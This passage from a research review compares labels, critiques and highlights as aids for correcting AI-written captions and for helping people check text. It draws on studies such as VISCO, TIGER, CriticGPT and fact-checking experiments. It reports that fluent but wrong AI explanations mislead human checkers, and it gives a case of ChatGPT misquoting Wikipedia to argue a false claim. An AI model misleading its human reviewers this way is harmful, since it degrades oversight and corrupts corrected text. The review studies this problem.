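where $E$ scores how well a response agrees with the document $D$, $r$ is the original and $\hat r$ is the refined version. Fixing one of two errors can count as a success by this standard, whereas a rater asked whether the sentence is accurate should still say no. The method also allows the refining model to differ from the one that wrote the answer. An earlier method, Self-Refine, used one model for everything and so relied on that model's ability to judge its own work.

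The most useful experiment on the quality of feedback is in *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,645 answers to questions about images, with the reasoning behind each answer. Three trained annotators labeled every reasoning step and explained what was wrong with the faulty ones. Vision-language models then tried to correct the answers, using either these human critiques or critiques they had written themselves.

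The score, called correction gain, is the percentage of wrong answers that a model corrects minus the percentage of right answers that it spoils:

| Model | Gain with human critiques | Gain with its own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 58.9 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |

The best models could use a critique well but struggled to write one. A model can have a positive gain and still lower overall accuracy, because 1,143 of the answers were right and only 502 were wrong. For example, a model that corrected 30% of the wrong answers and spoiled 15% of the right ones would have a gain of 15, but it would correct about 151 answers and spoil about 171.

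Some of the advantage of human critiques must come from their labels. These labels reliably showed which answers were already right, so a model could leave those unchanged. For a yes-or-no question, a label that marks an answer wrong also reveals the right one.

Wu and colleagues varied the amount of detail in the feedback. Adding labels for individual steps and then explanations consistently improved the corrections when the feedback came from humans, but when it came from models, the extra detail didn't consistently help and sometimes made the corrections worse.

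This is the closest available test of critiques against labels. The models could see the image throughout, so a true explanation evidently helps even a reviser that can check the source itself. A false explanation can be worse than none. However, many of the questions involved mathematics or science, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect could be quite different for newer models correcting captions.

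### Whether the faulty text misleads the critic

These critics usually look at the faulty text and the source together. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* that a false claim in the text can influence how the critic interprets the source. If a caption mentions a boat, for example, the critic may be more inclined to see one in the image and endorse the claim.

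Their alternative, TIGER, keeps the two apart. A model lists the facts in the image as triples, such as (motorcycle, in, street), before any caption exists. It then extracts triples from the caption without looking at the image. A fixed formula compares the lists and gives each claim $f$ in the caption a risk score,

$$r(f) = \big(1 - s(f)\big) + \lambda\, c(f).$$

Support, $s(f)$, is high if the claim closely matches an observed fact, or if another claim about the same thing does. Conflict, $c(f)$, is high if an observed fact is about the same subject but says something different, and $\lambda$ sets how much conflict counts. Here is how the scores might look for the motorcycle photograph, with invented values and $\lambda = 1$:

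| Claim | Support | Conflict | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rider is doing a wheelie | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The rider is practising for a show | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| The motorcycle is parked at the roadside | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

The practice claim is risky because nothing supports it, and the parking claim is risky because the image contradicts it. TIGER selects a fixed share of the claims, starting with the riskiest, and the model revises them using the image. TIGER then extracts the claims again and repeats the process, for five rounds in the main test on captions.

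TIGER selects a share of the claims instead of using a cutoff, so it sends some for repair even if the caption is entirely correct. Its feedback lists suspect claims without a written correction, which makes it closer to a set of labels than to a critique. This can work because the reviser sees the image.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected total risk after $T$ rounds satisfies

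$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^{(T)}\big] \le (1 - \alpha\varepsilon)^T R^{(0)} + \frac{\beta + \xi}{\alpha\varepsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of claims selected, $\varepsilon$ is the progress made on each, and $\beta$ and $\xi$ allow for side effects and extraction errors. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first term falls to 44% of its starting value after five rounds. But the guarantee covers only TIGER's own risk score. If the model misreads the image when it lists the facts, a false claim can have a low risk.

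TIGER did better than Volcano, a method in which a model critiques its answer and then revises it, on images, audio and video. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as the underlying model, 7% of the original captions for photographs from the COCO collection mentioned an object that wasn't there. That figure was still 7% after Volcano but fell to 5% after TIGER. The share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 6.9% to 4.2% after Volcano and to 3.5% after TIGER.

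This comparison is weaker evidence against critiques than it seems. Zhao and colleagues prompted the same general model that TIGER used instead of using the trained Volcano model, whereas VNLI-Critique was trained on human rationales. In their formula for Volcano, the reviser receives the answer and the critique but not the image, while TIGER's reviser does receive the image. TIGER also ran for five rounds and Volcano for three. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

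Another test isolates the parts of TIGER more cleanly, because the revision step stays the same:

| Feedback for the reviser | Captions with an absent object | Similarity to reference captions (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7% | 0.588 |
| Written after seeing image and caption together | 8% | 0.528 |
| Written from separate lists of facts | 7% | 0.603 |
| Claims selected by risk score | 5% | 0.643 |

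The claim that self-correction can amplify hallucinations is based on a rise in the hallucination rate from 7% to 8%, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The drop in BERTScore is more convincing. Separating the lists only returned the hallucination rate to its starting level. The further improvement came with the risk scores, so choosing which claims to repair may matter more than hiding the caption from the critic.

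Zhao and colleagues also looked for direct signs of bias, using 1,000 photographs of familiar settings, such as a beach, that each lacked an object often found there. Feedback written from the image and caption together mentioned the absent object in 5% of cases, compared with 4% for feedback written from separate lists and 2% for TIGER's selected claims. A mention isn't necessarily an error, though, since a good critique may correctly say "There is no boat."

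The objection also applies to binary labels, because a yes-or-no checker has to read the claim too. There is some evidence that such checkers accept claims too readily. In *VISCO*, the models judged answers and reasoning steps incorrect less often than people did, and one model rejected only 5.7% of its inputs. VNLI-Critique's critique prompt already states that the sentence is wrong, so this kind of bias would matter mainly at the verdict stage, where it could cause the model to miss errors.

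Training might make critics less agreeable, but the evidence is hard to interpret. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a version of LLaVA-OneVision-72B trained in evaluation, had a correction gain 25.6 points higher than the original when each model used its own critiques and 25.5 points higher when both used human critiques. The training may therefore have made the model better at using critiques without necessarily making it better at writing them.

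A critic can also write a critique with less exposure to the faulty claims. Wu and colleagues' LookBack method turns the information in an answer into questions, has the model answer them from the image, and then has it write a critique based on the results. The questions can still contain false assumptions, since asking about a car's color assumes there is a car. Even so, LookBack's critiques raised GPT-4o's correction gain from 28.8 to 34.9 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 24.9 to 36.4.

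## What critiques do for people who check text

The argument for showing critiques to people has three steps:

1. A critique points to a particular place in the source.
2. Checking that place takes less time than checking the whole text.
3. A person with a critique will therefore find more errors.

This works well for the motorcycle caption, because an editor only has to look at where the motorcycle is. It works less well when the critique is that something is missing from the source. An editor who reads "the article doesn't mention a stabbing" has to read the whole article to confirm it.

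The argument also assumes that people check the critique, but a fluent critique may persuade them even when it is wrong. They may then stop looking for errors it doesn't mention.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the argument early on in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to criticize summaries that each cover one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They then asked paid labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

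The labelers with critiques listed about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. They found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, up from 54%, and rated them lower (4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6). Most of the flaws they listed came from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

A longer list could just mean that labelers accepted bad critiques. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. The writers later judged whether the labelers had found the flaw and whether their other complaints were valid.

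| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the lists grew while the share of valid complaints hardly changed, so the number of invalid complaints also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

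Labelers took slightly longer with critiques, mostly because they wrote more. The task took at most about ten minutes, so there was little time to save.

The 50% figure probably overstates the benefit for checking facts. Most of the model's critiques were about things a summary left out, and the number of accuracy complaints rose only modestly. Saunders and colleagues also compared critiques only with no help. A label marking the summary as flawed might have made people search harder and find some of the planted flaws themselves.

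### Errors that a model detects but doesn't explain

Critiques can help people only with errors that the critic manages to put into words. To see how many errors this leaves out, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in different ways:

- **Generation:** pick one at random.
- **Discrimination:** pick the one that the model's yes-or-no score rates as less likely to be flawed.
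- **Critique:** have the model criticize both answers and a person judge the critiques, then pick the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

One way to score each method is its win rate against a random choice from the same pair. Random picking scores 0.5. A perfect judge scores 0.75, because half the time the random choice is the same answer, which counts as a tie. The gap of interest is

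$$\text{gap} = W_{\text{discrimination}} - W_{\text{critique}}.$$

If it is positive, the yes-or-no score contains information about flaws that the critiques leave out.

The gap was positive for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, and negative for addition and for multiple-choice questions about a passage. An addition error is easy to state. If a model gives 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629, the critique can simply be that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. With summaries, the model might recognize the style of a labeler whose work tends to have flaws, without finding a specific flaw to report.

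Larger models didn't have a smaller gap on summaries. These were 2022 models, so the gap may be quite different now. Still, the result is a reason to keep a checker's score even when the checker also writes critiques, because a low score with no convincing critique may still mean something is wrong.

### Real bugs and invented bugs

OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe the training in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of the code, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that they would rate highly.

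Critiques with more comments caught more of the real bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of comments}.$$

Suppose one candidate critique has a predicted rating of 2.0 and two comments, while another has a rating of 1.4 and five comments. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two-comment critique scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the five-comment critique scores higher, 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would help human reviewers most.

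They also had contractors review code with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. These reviews were more comprehensive than those by contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those by unaided contractors. The contractors evidently rejected some, but not all, of the false critiques. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones.

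In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged the problem serious enough to substantially lower the answer's rating. When other contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

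The difference between 24% and 6% isn't all due to the critiques' content. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Reviewers who knew only that an answer had been flagged might also have found problems in more than 6% of cases.

Later studies of code review support some of the worries. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code either from scratch or starting from a ready-made review. Those who started from an automated review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They concentrated on the places it mentioned, so they may have missed problems elsewhere. They also saved no time, because they had to verify the comments. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers reported that an AI reviewer saved them time, and two complained of factual errors.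 *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at another company generally preferred starting from an AI review to requesting help as needed, though this depended on how well they knew the code.

### When the explanation is wrong

The clearest evidence that wrong explanations persuade people comes from a fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Si, Goyal and colleagues, a different team from the one that developed FaithLens, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia.

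Each person judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages, averaging 188 words each. Others saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same passages. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. The table gives the percentage of human judgments that were correct, separately for the claims ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong.

| Help | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
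|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), and much more accurate with either than with no help (59%). They were faster with explanations, taking 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had guessed.

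Which kind of help is better depends on how often the explanations are right. If that share is $p$, explanations lead to more correct judgments than passages when

$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ has to exceed about 0.70. This is only a rough guide, because people might trust a less accurate model less. Still, VNLI-Critique's estimated share of correct critiques, once its false flags count, is 56% to 67%.

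As a remedy, Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where its single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. He was fifth, but in arguing for the claim, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia as saying he was third, and some people believed it.

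When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on such contradictions. In it, 308 people saw eight difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table gives the percentage of people who agreed with Theta.

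| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Wrong | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.2 | 76.9 |

Explanations increased agreement with correct and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When a wrong answer came with sources, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they didn't. More careful people may be more likely to click, so opening the links might not explain the whole difference.

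People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent). In one example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues hadn't added them deliberately, so differences between the questions could explain some of the effect.

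### Defending an answer and naming an error

These explanations support an answer that readers mostly can't check. Si and colleagues' explanation group had no passages to read, and Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web. An editor with the motorcycle photograph can check a critique of its caption in seconds, so wrong critiques of this kind should persuade fewer people.

A wrong explanation can mislead people even when they have the source. Si and colleagues' participants were right only 43% of the time when they had both the passages and a wrong explanation. They would have had to search almost 1,900 words to find the mistake. A critique of a long document could be just as hard to check if the critique doesn't point to a particular passage.

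The harm also differs, because someone who trusts a wrong defense leaves a false claim in place, while someone who trusts a wrong critique damages a correct sentence. An editor may also assume that a sentence is correct because the critic did not object to it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people checking AI annotations had a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, and that people with less favorable attitudes toward AI were more accurate.

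### Comparing labels, highlights and explanations

People working with a model can check text more accurately than either the people or the model alone. In *CANDY*, people checked Chinese claims from before 2023. Depending on their level of education, they were right 58% to 73% of the time alone and 79% to 85% with a language model, which scored 78% by itself. But this doesn't show whether the model's verdicts or its explanations improved their accuracy.

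In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separated the two by showing different groups of people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The fact-checker searched the web, and people used its output to help them check sentences written by Gemini. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and it was right about only 60.5% of them.

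Showing quotations from web pages, without reasoning or a verdict, worked best. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help.

Showing people both the reasoning and the verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong. In that case, the odds of a correct judgment fell by more than half (the regression coefficient was −0.77, and $e^{-0.77} \approx 0.46$). A wrong verdict alone did less harm, and its effect wasn't statistically significant. This suggests an explained label can mislead people more than a bare one, although Jain and colleagues don't report a direct test of that difference. Neither form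 significantly improved overall accuracy.

In a later round, once the participants had had more practice, quotations no longer helped. The full output, which now included the fact-checker's confidence, made people less accurate than they were with no help.

A study of machine translation compared highlights with written explanations. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. They decided once without help and again with one of four kinds:

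| Help | Correct decisions (%) | Changed from right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7 | 10.0 |
| Written explanation | 69.3 | 13.3 |
| Translation back into English | 71.6 | 7.2 |
| Questions answered from both texts | 76.5 | 7.8 |

Every kind of help except highlights significantly improved people's decisions. Explanations led to the most changes from right to wrong, yet people rated them just as helpful as the question tables. The comparison puts highlights at a disadvantage because they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. An editor checking an English caption could read the highlighted phrase.

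*HoT* (2025) found that people verified a model's answers about 15 seconds faster when highlights marked the supporting facts, but that the highlights also made them more inclined to believe the answers were right.

The question tables showed one answer based on the English original and another based on the translation, and readers judged for themselves. A critique could similarly set the caption's "parked at the side of the road" beside what the photograph shows, "in the middle of the street", without giving a verdict. Ki and colleagues didn't test this, but their results make it worth trying.

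No user study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a label, a highlight and a critique for checking summaries or image descriptions. Such a study would need to include correct sentences that the checker flags and wrong ones that it misses, so that it could measure how often critiques lead people to damage correct text or overlook other mistakes, as well as how they help people find errors.
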